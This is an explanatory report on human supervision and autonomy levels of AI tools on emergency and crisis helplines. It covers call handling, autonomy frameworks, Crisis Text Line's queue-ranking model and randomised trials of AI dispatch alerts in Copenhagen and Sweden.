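# Human supervision and autonomy of AI on emergency and crisis helplines

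## How do emergency and crisis lines work, and where does AI come in?

An emergency line is a telephone service, such as 911 in North America or 112 in the European Union, whose staff can send an ambulance, police or firefighters. A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service for people in emotional distress or at risk of suicide. The US national crisis line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, has used that number since July 2022 and connects people to a network of more than 200 independent centres.

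Emergency and crisis lines have long depended on a person who listens, judges how serious the matter is and decides what to do. Software now does parts of that work. Some only summarises a conversation once it is over, some advises the person answering, and some talks to callers with no human listening. Following a single contact (one call, text conversation or chat) from start to finish helps show what is at stake in handing any one part to software.

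### An emergency call

When a woman finds her father collapsed and dials 911, her phone company routes the call to an answering centre. The call sometimes reaches the wrong centre, because the area a mobile phone mast covers can straddle two jurisdictions, according to *Public Safety Dispatch Centers 102*, a guide from the dispatch equipment maker Zetron. The first centre then transfers her to the right one.

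The call taker answers and first asks where the caller is, then what has happened. Medical calls follow a script. According to CRESA's *What Happens When You Call 911*, call takers at one centre in Washington State use the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a standard set of questions that helps them decide whom to send, how many units and how urgently. The call taker also gives the call a priority, which matters most when there are more calls than crews. This triage (deciding how urgent a contact is and in what order people get help) does not delay the ambulance. According to City of Mesa's *How Does 911 Work?*, the call taker in Mesa, Arizona, sends details by computer to a police or fire dispatcher while still questioning the caller.

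The dispatcher decides which crew to send. Dispatch software recommends units based on the incident's location and type, as it did long before today's AI. Dispatchers also track the crew's progress and give the caller first-aid instructions until it arrives, according to Code for America's *Introduction to the Types of 911 Professionals and Their Roles*. In large centres the call taker and the dispatcher have separate jobs, while in small ones a single person may do both, and people often call either one a dispatcher. Both enter what they learn in the dispatch system, and the centre keeps a recording. The line's involvement usually ends when the crew arrives.

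A 112 call in Europe works similarly, though countries divide the tasks differently. In some, one operator questions the caller and sends help, while in others the first operator only identifies which service the caller needs and transfers the call.

### A crisis text conversation

A person who texts 988 first chooses between the Veterans Crisis Line, Spanish-language support and a local centre, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that oversees 988. *Suicide Prevention*, a July 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the fullest public account of what happens next. If the person chooses a local centre, the network uses the area code of their phone number to choose a state, so someone who has moved and kept their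 old number reaches counsellors in the state they left. SAMHSA plans to route texts by approximate location from April 2027, as it already does for most calls.

In most states, a message to a crisis line goes to a shared portal, where any available counsellor in the state, paid or volunteer, can take it. If nobody answers within five minutes (two for a phone call), the system sends the person to a national backup centre, whose staff know less about the services nearby.

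Early in the conversation, the counsellor asks whether he has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether he has done anything to harm himself today. If he has had such thoughts, the counsellor asks how strongly he wants to die, whether he intends to act, whether he has the means and ability, and what might hold him back. They then work out a safety plan covering warning signs, ways of coping and people he can turn to. Before the conversation ends, the counsellor offers a follow-up contact if he needs one. If he is in immediate danger and they cannot make him safe together, the counsellor asks the local 911 centre to send someone. GAO puts the average text conversation at 53 minutes and the average call at 14.

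### Where AI comes in

Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, say it is unknown how widely crisis lines use AI. They are screening 3,380 research records to find out and expect results by winter 2027. They already know that some lines are exploring uses that include assessing suicide risk, identifying what a conversation is about, tracking what counsellors do and reminding them of steps in the process. For emergency lines, *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026) covers AI-assisted products that companies sell as a way to reduce call handlers' work.

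A line may use several of the tools below or none.

| Step | Who decides on an emergency line | Who decides on a crisis line | AI tool that may come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Call taker | Whichever counsellor is free | Live translation; a voice agent for non-emergency calls |
| Assessing | Call taker, using scripted questions | Counsellor, with a supervisor to consult | An alert for signs of cardiac arrest; a suicide-risk score based on the messages |
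| Ranking | Call taker | Managers, through the queue's rules | A suggested priority; a queue reordered by risk |
| Replying | Call taker or dispatcher | Counsellor | Prompts for the next question; a drafted reply |
| Sending help | Dispatcher | Counsellor, ideally with a supervisor's approval | Recommended units; a warning to a supervisor about a dangerous conversation |
| Recording | Call taker and dispatcher | Counsellor | A transcript and a draft summary |
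| Following up | Quality reviewer | Counsellor, then a supervisor | Automatic scoring of how the worker handled the contact |

Where a tool sits in this sequence affects who can notice its mistakes. A counsellor who dislikes a drafted reply can delete it. But if a model wrongly moves someone down the queue, staff have nothing to compare with the model's score, because that person has not yet spoken to anybody.

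### How lines supervise their human staff

Emergency and crisis lines had ways of catching mistakes before AI arrived, and any new arrangement has to work alongside them. Emergency centres have supervisors on shift and record calls, and reviewers replay a sample to check whether the call taker followed the script.

Crisis lines do much the same, and the Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs and veterans can reach through 988, has published results. Reviewers known as silent monitors score contacts against 48 standards, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, the failure rate was below 5 percent on all but three standards. One of the exceptions was screening for a suicidal plan or intent, among the most important steps, which responders failed 5 percent of the time. These responders are trained, and the line has roughly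 one supervisor for every nine of them, so their failure rate on this step is a useful comparison when a vendor quotes an error rate for software.

Centres in the 988 network must follow a common policy on suicide risk, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), which the network last revised in June 2024. Counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation. Their hardest judgement is whether someone is at "imminent risk". The companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* (2024), defines this as staff believing, from the information they have, that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts.

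When the counsellor reaches that conclusion, the policy calls for the least invasive step that will keep the person safe. Sending police or an ambulance against someone's wishes is a last resort, allowed only when the person will not or cannot help keep themselves safe, or when an attempt is already under way. In those cases, the counsellor must request help with or without consent.

A supervisor must be reachable during all hours of operation. Ideally the counsellor gets the supervisor's approval before asking 911 to send anyone, and approval from a colleague with no supervisory role does not count. Practice may be looser, since the definition of imminent risk in Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* has the counsellor decide in consultation with a supervisor "if available".

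After every request for an emergency dispatch, a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a gentler approach would have worked. This review looks for unnecessary dispatches. If a counsellor misses the danger and sends nobody, the rule doesn't trigger a review, and the centre will learn of the mistake only through routine monitoring or from what happens later. The policy assigns all these judgements to staff and has no provision on software that makes or influences them.

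The network scheduled the policy's next review for May 2026. The latest version listed on its public page, 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation*, is from 2024, but the page is undated, so it does not show whether the review has taken place.

### Why lines are looking for help

Demand for 988 has grown every year. GAO counted about 19.1 million contacts between July 2022 and September 2025. Over that period, monthly calls rose from 245,905 to 460,264, and monthly texts from 33,279 to 119,747. KFF, a health policy research organisation, put the total at 23.3 million by March 2026 in *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), with volume 15 percent higher than a year earlier.

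Most callers get through. The share of calls that counsellors answered rose from about 83 percent in July 2022 to about 90 percent in September 2025, and the average wait stayed under 40 seconds throughout. The newest figures are similar. The state and territory results in 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) add up to 499,810 calls. Centres in the caller's own state answered 86 percent of them, about 5 percent went to national backup, and in about 9 percent the caller disconnected before anyone answered. Some of those callers will have changed their minds or lost the connection, so the 9 percent overstates how often the service failed. Results also differ widely between states, with Texas centres answering only 68 percent of their calls.

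The strain shows mainly in texts and chats. During fiscal year 2025, the monthly average wait for a text ranged from about one minute to about nine, and the monthly answer rate for chats fell as low as 77 percent. Local centres answered 83 percent of all calls in September 2025 but only 43 percent of texts and 39 percent of chats.

Conversation length explains a good part of this. Based on that month's volumes and average conversation lengths, texts took up about as many minutes as calls, although there were only about a quarter as many of them. Some counsellors handle two or more text conversations at once, which eases the load somewhat. Even so, texting is the fastest-growing part of the service and has the longest conversations, which makes tools that draft replies or write up notes look attractive.

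Hiring more counsellors is the obvious alternative, but centres find it difficult. KFF cites a 2025 survey of call centre leaders in which about three in four centres reported staff shortages. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed had trouble recruiting and keeping staff, which they blamed on stressful work, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours. The remedies officials described to GAO were conventional, such as better training, higher salaries and a dashboard that forecasts call volume. The shortage explains why managers are interested in AI, but it is not evidence that AI would help.

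Bringing AI into crisis lines could also put existing benefits at risk. *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) describes a study that found nearly 4,400 fewer suicides among teenagers and young adults than researchers had projected for the period from 988's launch to the end of 2024. A comparison with a projection cannot prove that the line caused the difference, but it suggests that the service, with people handling the conversations, may already be saving lives.

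### How to read an accuracy figure

Claims about tools that flag emergencies usually rest on one or more of three measures, and it is easy to confuse them. Suppose a tool listens to 1,000 calls, of which 20 are cardiac arrests, with these results:

| | Tool raises a flag | Tool stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Any other call | 49 | 931 | 980 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of true emergencies that the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. **Specificity** is the share of other contacts that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95 percent. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.

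So a tool with 95 percent specificity can still be wrong three times out of four when it raises an alarm. This happens because cardiac arrests are rare. The tool wrongly flags about 49 of the 980 ordinary calls and correctly flags 16 of the 20 cardiac arrests. If 200 of the 1,000 calls were cardiac arrests, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 160 correct flags and 40 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise to 80 percent. The positive predictive value from a trial in which emergencies were common is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a dispatcher will face on an ordinary shift. The four missed cardiac arrests are a different problem, because the tool gives the dispatcher no sign that anything is wrong.

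## How are levels of AI autonomy on a helpline classified?

An autonomy level describes how far an AI system carries out a given task without a human decision. How much harm results when the software misses a cardiac arrest depends partly on this level. If the software only advises a call taker who is working through scripted questions, she may still recognise the arrest, but nobody will if the software is the only listener.

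Helplines have no standard scale of their own for AI autonomy. The published schemes come from engineering, robotics and psychotherapy, and they don't all classify systems by the same criterion, so two people can call a system "semi-autonomous" and mean different things.

### Ten degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split the work that people and machines share into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On an emergency call, these could be transcribing the caller's words, estimating the chance of a cardiac arrest, recommending an ambulance and sending it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For choosing and carrying out an action, the three researchers used a ten-point scale:

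1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only when asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it.
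10. It chooses and acts without any reference to the human.

For a helpline, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. If software proposes sending an ambulance just as the dispatcher turns to another screen, the ambulance leaves at level 6 but not at level 5. Most helplines do not need such fine distinctions at the upper end of the scale, since a caller is unlikely to notice any difference between levels 8 and 9.

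### In, on or out of the loop

Policy documents more often use three looser terms, which *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) sets out in detail. With a human in the loop, a person influences every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its task independently.

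Each arrangement has a drawback. A person who must act on every decision can become a bottleneck. A supervisor has to keep track of both the system and its surroundings, and supervises badly if she trusts the system too much and rarely steps in, or trusts it too little and keeps interrupting. People left out of the loop lose practice and awareness of the situation, which makes it harder for them to take over when something fails.

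Methnani and colleagues also argue that a human can be present without having control. The person may know too little to influence the outcome sensibly, or may control one part of the process but not another that matters more. The three terms describe the human's position but don't specify what the person can see or do from it.

A fourth term, human in command, means that people set the conditions under which a system may run and decide how to evaluate it. A helpline's managers can be in command of a system even while nobody is watching it.

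### Schemes made for therapy and counselling

In *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (2026), Zac Imel of the University of Utah and colleagues sort automated therapy into categories, which University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* summarises as follows:

- Category A: a chatbot delivers messages that humans wrote in advance, following a decision tree.
- Category B: AI reviews therapists' sessions and gives feedback or ratings.
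- Category C: AI suggests interventions or phrasing, and a human therapist delivers the care.
- Category D: AI generates its own responses and talks to patients directly, possibly with supervision.

Category A is not the least autonomous category, even though it comes first. A scripted chatbot may talk to someone with no human present, which gives it more independence than any tool in Category C. It is less risky only in that humans wrote every message, so it cannot produce wording that nobody foresaw. Category B covers two different arrangements. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In*, it includes both summaries that a human can use later for quality control and live feedback that lets a therapist adjust during the session.

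The Utah group favours starting with lower-risk tools. Vivek Srikumar, a co-author of the paper, asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version when note-taking software would already make clinicians' lives easier. The group is also working with SafeUT, Utah's text-based crisis line, on tools that evaluate counsellors' sessions. Imel co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI to improve the quality of behavioural health services, so he has a commercial interest in the kind of tool the group recommends.

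*AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three approaches by the AI's place in the relationship between counsellor and client. Autonomous bots take the counsellor's place. Simulators take the client's place, so that trainees can practise without putting anyone at risk. Augmentation tools provide risk alerts, draft replies and notes in the counsellor's workspace, where the client does not see them.

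Some of the autonomous bots conduct whole interventions with no clinician watching, while others make first contact and pass people on. Limbic Access, for example, handles self-referrals to Britain's National Health Service and sends clinicians a structured risk report. Tess, which offers psychological education by text message and web chat, ends the session when a user expresses suicidal intent. That may be defensible for a wellbeing app, but a crisis line that did the same would cut off the people it exists to help unless a counsellor took over immediately.

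Steigerwald and colleagues write that with augmentation tools, all clinical decisions remain under human control. The tools are designed that way, but in practice human control depends on counsellors reading the drafts before sending them. The category also includes tools that require very different amounts of checking, such as those that summarise a conversation afterwards and those that draft replies during it.

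Two other schemes sort mainly by what the AI can do. In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) propose five stages, from systems that can pass a written test of knowledge to systems technically capable of conducting therapy alone. They reject Srikumar's comparison with self-driving cars because they think therapy has different demands and aims. They acknowledge that a system's autonomy may not match its ability, since developers can let a fairly simple system deal with patients by itself. A helpline manager therefore has to judge a system's autonomy by what the line allows it to do, not by its test scores.

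*BehaviorSFT* (2025) adapts the 0-to-5 scale for self-driving cars to AI systems in medicine. At level 2, the AI responds when a clinician asks, for instance by summarising recent laboratory results. At level 3, it makes suggestions without being asked, such as pointing out a possible omission in a care plan. In both examples, the clinician still decides what to do. A more useful idea for helplines, also taken from self-driving cars, is that a system may act only within a defined range of conditions. On a helpline, these operating limits might restrict a voice agent to non-emergency calls in English, with a human taking every other contact.

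### Five levels for helplines

The five levels below are a working synthesis of these schemes, not an established standard. Each level depends on whether the AI works during or after the contact and what a human has to do before its output takes effect. The examples show the same task at each level, spotting suicide risk among people who text a crisis line.

| Level | What the AI does | Spotting suicide risk among texters |
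|---|---|---|
| After-contact review | Works only once the contact is over, for example by scoring or summarising it | Software searches last night's conversations for signs of risk that counsellors missed |
| Advice | Shows an alert, score or suggestion, and a human decides what to do | A risk score appears beside each waiting texter, and the counsellor chooses whom to take |
| Approval | Drafts a message or proposes an action, and nothing happens until a human accepts it | Software proposes moving a texter to the front, and a supervisor accepts or refuses |
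| Supervised autonomy | Acts on its own while a human watches and can take over | Software moves the texter, and a supervisor watches the queue and can change the order |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Acts, and no human watches at the time | Software sets the order and gives each free counsellor the next person |

The published schemes fit these levels only roughly:

| Level | Ten-point scale | Loop term | Utah categories | Approaches in Steigerwald and colleagues |
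|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-contact review | 1 during the contact | None | B, if feedback comes afterwards | Post-session analysis, which they treat as an emerging hybrid |
| Advice | 2 to 4 | Human in the loop | B, if feedback comes live; C | Augmentation: risk alerts |
| Approval | 5 | Human in the loop | C, if the therapist can send a suggested message as it stands | Augmentation: draft replies |
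| Supervised autonomy | 6 and 7 | Human on the loop | A or D, with someone watching | Autonomous bots, if someone watches |
| Unsupervised autonomy | 8 to 10 | Human out of the loop | A or D, with nobody watching | Autonomous bots, including those that refer people on |

The table has no row for simulators because they don't involve real callers. Neither counselling scheme covers ranking a queue, because both start with the conversation between a client and a counsellor or bot, and ranking happens before that.

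A higher level means less human involvement, but not always more danger. A recorded message that gives a centre's opening hours runs unsupervised and can do little harm. A risk score counts only as advice, but a misleading one may lead a tired counsellor to believe that a suicidal person can wait. Reviewing a conversation afterwards cannot change it, but a bad score could still lead to a counsellor losing her job or a caller getting no follow-up.

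### Why the level belongs to a task

One product may transcribe a call, suggest the next question and write the summary, with a different amount of human checking for each task. Calling the whole product "human-in-the-loop" hides those differences.

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues that the need for human oversight depends entirely on the task. He proposes defining the task, describing how the AI does it, and comparing that with how people do it. By that method, booking a follow-up appointment may need little supervision, while making a definitive diagnosis may need a great deal.

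Other contributors disagree. Arthur Kleinman holds that a human must always be in the loop and that AI should never operate independently of clinical judgement. The legal scholar Hank Greely would require a human until evidence shows that, for some interventions and patients, AI does at least as well without one. But even Kleinman's rule must specify which tasks it covers before anyone can apply it, because a helpline can put a trained person in every conversation and still leave an earlier, consequential decision to software.

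Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. In 2013, its first year, counsellors read all the waiting messages and relied on gut feeling to decide who needed help most, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *using data to help people in distress get help faster*. The charity's chief data scientist called the process slow.

Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, from July 2017, dates the first automated help to the same year. Staff chose 50 words mostly by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If one of them appeared in a person's opening messages, the software highlighted the conversation in orange and moved it to the top of the queue. The filter missed someone who wrote about walking towards a bridge, and it flagged people who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal, because it matched the word "suicidal".

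The charity then replaced the list with a model that learned from past conversations. After each conversation, counsellors had recorded in a survey whether the texter was at high risk. The model looked for words and phrases in the opening messages that went with that answer, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(phrase, high risk) = log [ P(phrase and high risk) ÷ (P(phrase) × P(high risk)) ]

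The fraction compares how often the phrase and high risk occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose 5 percent of all texters are at high risk, but 20 percent of those who use a certain phrase are. The fraction is then 4, its logarithm is positive, and the phrase counts as a sign of high risk. A phrase equally common among high-risk texters and other texters scores zero.

In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52 percent fewer false alarms than the keyword list and had a 13 percent lower miss rate. The 13 percent is a relative reduction, so if the list had missed 30 of every 100 people at imminent risk, the model would still have missed about 26. Crisis Text Line also reported 90.2 percent accuracy, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the texters were at risk. If 9.8 percent were, software that never flagged anybody would also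 have been 90.2 percent accurate.

A later version used neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that it identified 86 percent of people at severe imminent risk, missing about one in seven, but gives no figure for false alarms. The software read only the opening messages, so a plain greeting gave it little information. The post also describes an evening in December 2017 when an Instagram post brought a record number of texters. One wrote that they had just taken an overdose. The software moved that person to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found them within an hour. This is an example of fast ranking at its best, and it doesn't tell us how often the software left people in similar danger waiting.

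Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* repeated the 86 percent figure, though by then the charity had over 200 million messages, up from 65 million. The figure may well be an old measurement, since it stayed the same despite that growth. The practice continued until at least October 2023, when a participant who appeared to work for the service described it in the chat of an online meeting (Crisis Now, *988 Crisis Jam*, 2023).

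The model was trained on counsellors' survey answers, and counsellors hold the conversations, assess the risk again and contact emergency services if necessary. But the model orders the queue, and no human approves the order before it takes effect. In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), founder Nancy Lublin said that an algorithm ranks people by severity and a counsellor then cares for them.

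So the ranking task is at one of the two autonomous levels, depending on what counsellors can see and do. Crisis Text Line wrote in 2017 that counsellors monitored the queue around the clock. The ranking ran under supervised autonomy if they could read the waiting messages and take someone from lower in the queue, and under unsupervised autonomy if they only received the next person. In its two posts on the system, the charity does not explain which applied.

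Crisis Text Line takes the opposite approach to drafting replies. Its *Code of Conduct*, updated in March 2026, forbids volunteers to use outside AI services for anything connected with texters' conversations, including writing messages, and describes the service as a human-to-human connection. This description fits the conversation itself, but software influences how long a person waits for it to begin.

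### Where the level is hard to tell

Changing a default setting can be enough to move a system from one level to another. For example, a tool might draft replies for a counsellor. If it sends a draft only when she presses "send", the level is approval. If it sends the draft after 15 seconds unless she presses "cancel", the level is supervised autonomy, because her inaction counts as consent. A vendor could describe both versions as giving counsellors the final say, so telling them apart requires asking what happens when the counsellor does nothing.

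Alerts that never appear are harder to classify. When a tool that warns of cardiac arrest raises an alert, it is giving advice, and the call taker decides what to do. When its estimate doesn't pass a threshold, it shows nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, four real arrests produce no alert. The call taker can still recognise them herself, so the tool has not taken over her task. But it has filtered what reaches her with no human checking the result, and the person who set the threshold decided in advance how many emergencies it would miss. Showing the score on every call would give her more to check but would also distract her more.

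Researchers sometimes run a tool on live calls and hide its alerts from staff for a more innocent reason, to compare them with what happened. The software runs during the call, but nobody acts on its alerts until later, so in practice its level is after-contact review.

A system's autonomy level can overstate how much control people have when they have little time to act. Suppose one supervisor watches 20 AI conversations at once, each lasting 53 minutes, the average for a text conversation with 988. If she divides her attention evenly, each conversation gets less than three minutes of it, and she will probably be looking elsewhere when a dangerous message arrives. Approval has the same problem if a counsellor with several open conversations has only a few seconds to read each draft. The counsellor formally makes the decision, but may lack the information to make it or any realistic alternative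 to accepting the draft. Methnani and colleagues describe this as the gap between presence and control. A useful description of a system would therefore include how many contacts each person oversees and how long they have to act, as well as the level.

The level of autonomy can also change during a shift. Roboticists call this variable autonomy, and Methnani and colleagues recommend it as a way to keep people in control without overloading them with small decisions. An operator takes over some functions when conditions demand it and hands them back afterwards. On a helpline, a staff shortage is a more likely reason for a change. A line could send callers who wait too long to a voice agent, much as 988 sends them to its national backup centres. Such a system would go from human control to being largely autonomous when the line is busiest and supervisors have the least time to watch it.

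A system's level of autonomy can change without anyone changing a setting. A ranking algorithm has almost no influence when three counsellors are free and two people are waiting, because everyone gets an answer at once, but it largely determines who waits longest when a hundred people are waiting. Supervised autonomy becomes unsupervised when the only supervisor takes a call herself, and approval becomes close to autonomy when counsellors stop reading drafts towards the end of a shift. A log that records the system's settings but not who was watching would show the same level all night, so anyone later investigating a contact that went badly could not tell from it whether a human had a real chance to step in.

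## Do dispatchers recognise more emergencies when AI advises them?

Two randomised trials have tested AI advice in live emergency work. In Copenhagen, alerts for cardiac arrest made no clear difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised. In central Sweden, risk scores modestly improved dispatchers' choice of which waiting patient should get the next ambulance. Both systems only gave advice, and in both trials dispatchers sometimes did not follow recommendations that turned out to be right.

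### Alerts for cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops, their chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for every minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from a bystander's description and then talk the bystander through chest compressions. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

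Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran a model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1 percent of the arrests, while the dispatchers who took the calls had recognised 72.5 percent. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 for the dispatchers. These results were a good reason to try the model on live calls.

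The software turns the conversation into text and re-estimates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. If the caller says the patient is unconscious, the probability rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it may cross the threshold for an alert, which appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The model uses only words. Its developers excluded background sound because passing buses and scraping chairs had set off false alarms, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). Two of the Copenhagen researchers took part in that assessment.

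Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the alerts from September 2018 to December 2019. When the model flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. In the control group, the software recorded the time but displayed nothing, so the dispatcher could not tell whether it was running. The trial included 5,242 flagged calls. The researchers then excluded calls that the national register did not confirm as cardiac arrests. They also excluded some others, such as repeat calls and cases where resuscitation had begun before the call, leaving 654 arrests.

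Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1 percent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when they did not. If the alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 15 times in 100 (P = .15). (One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups' counts, but the percentages and the results table make clear which count belongs to which group.) Dispatchers began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 percent of the calls with alerts and 61.9 percent of those without, and this difference was not significant either.

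The alerts did not help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests faster either. Dispatchers took an average of about 1.7 minutes in both groups. They recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the model detected it when the software showed the alert, and 22 seconds after when it hid the alert.

### What the Copenhagen trial could not detect

The result does not rule out a useful effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to about 7 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers in the 2014 recordings. But dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points, less than the trial was designed to detect.

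Dispatchers had so little room to improve because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged. They recognised 77.5 percent of all 1,110 arrests in the calls the model processed. The exclusions may account for part of the difference, but trained nurses probably also recognise most arrests that are clear enough from the conversation for software to spot.

The comparison leaves out the arrests that the model did not flag, about 166 given its sensitivity of 85.0 percent. Zicari and colleagues report that the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer. If so, a dispatcher is a poor safeguard when the model fails to flag an arrest, because she tends to miss the same ones.

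Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) examined the model's errors in *When the machine is wrong*. According to a summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of research on AI in dispatch, missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. The model was trained on Danish calls, while some dispatchers also speak English or German. It also missed more arrests when the caller was not with the patient.

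The main result also cannot show the effect of false alarms, because the researchers removed 4,283 of them after randomisation, more than six for every cardiac arrest they analysed. Comparing recognition of real arrests captures any benefit of the alerts but not their harms, such as longer calls or needless ambulances. It cannot show whether dispatchers accept incorrect alerts either.

The servers were also too small, so the model processed only about three quarters of the 226,130 calls received during the trial. The downtime affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally, so it did not bias the comparison, but a dispatcher who had come to rely on the alerts would have been without them on about one call in four.

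### Why most of the alerts were wrong

The model processed 169,049 calls, and about one in 152 was a cardiac arrest. Applying the published sensitivity and specificity to those totals gives approximate numbers of correct and false alarms:

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Arrests recognised, out of 1,110 | about 860 | about 944 |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
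| False alarms, out of 167,939 other calls | about 670 | about 4,370 |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The model's positive predictive value is close to 18 percent, with 944 correct alerts and 4,370 false alarms. Its specificity is 2.2 percentage points lower than the dispatchers', which over nearly 168,000 calls adds up to about 3,700 more false alarms than the dispatchers made.

For half its alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the model could raise only about 944 false alarms, which would require a specificity of 99.4 percent. The developers could also raise the alert threshold, but then the model would miss more arrests. They favoured sensitivity because they judged a missed arrest much more harmful than a false alarm.

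### What following every alert would have cost

The Copenhagen data also allow a comparison between advice and a higher level of autonomy. If the service had required dispatchers to treat every alert as a cardiac arrest, the software would in effect have made the decision, whatever the dispatcher's formal role.

Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, the 22 they missed in the group with alerts and the 32 they missed in the control group. (The gap in sensitivity across all 1,110 arrests comes to about 84, but the trial analysed only 654 of those arrests.) However, 1,519 people who were not in cardiac arrest would have received the full response, an ambulance and a doctor's car, instead of a lesser one. That is about 28 extra emergency responses for each additional arrest recognised, and it would have raised the total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent,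 from 56,449 to 57,968.

Whether following every alert is worthwhile depends on how much recognition improves survival. Fewer than one in ten people generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. If all 54 patients would otherwise have died, and earlier chest compressions had saved one in ten, following every alert would have saved about five lives over 16 months, with roughly 280 extra responses per life saved. The trial did not measure survival, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that measuring it would have required either several centres or about eight years.

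A 2.7 percent increase would matter most when every ambulance was busy, because a false alarm could then delay help for someone else. The person wrongly thought to be in cardiac arrest faces a smaller risk, since prolonged chest compressions can break ribs, although a conscious person would probably resist them.

Zicari and colleagues ask whether dispatchers should have to follow the alerts. They argue that it makes no difference to the patient whether a dispatcher ignored a correct alert or abandoned her own correct suspicion because the software gave no alert. Since the model is more sensitive than the dispatchers, letting them ignore it can be expected to lead to more deaths. They weigh this against the value of keeping a person in control and responsible, and the danger that a wrong alert will override a dispatcher's correct judgement.

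Dispatchers can also take a middle course and respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, which takes seconds and commits no ambulance. Zicari and colleagues say that Copenhagen's dispatchers were instructed to do this, whereas the trial paper says that those who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. The difference matters because a dispatcher may reasonably refuse to send a doctor in response to an alert that is usually wrong, but still be willing to repeat two questions.

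### Risk scores for patients waiting for an ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish MADLAD trial, which concerned slower decisions. These arose when one ambulance became free and at least two patients were waiting for it. A nurse had already judged that each patient needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens. The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, first in Uppsala and later also in Västmanland.

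The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. In the other half, it calculated the scores but did not show them. In both groups, the dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and decided whom to help first.

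The score drew on the nurse's structured questions and typed notes. It combined predictions of four outcomes:

- abnormal findings when the crew first examined the patient
- a journey to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the ambulance crew
- admission to hospital within 72 hours, or death within 30 days

Abnormal findings carried four times the weight of either of the last two outcomes, and an emergency journey carried twice their weight.

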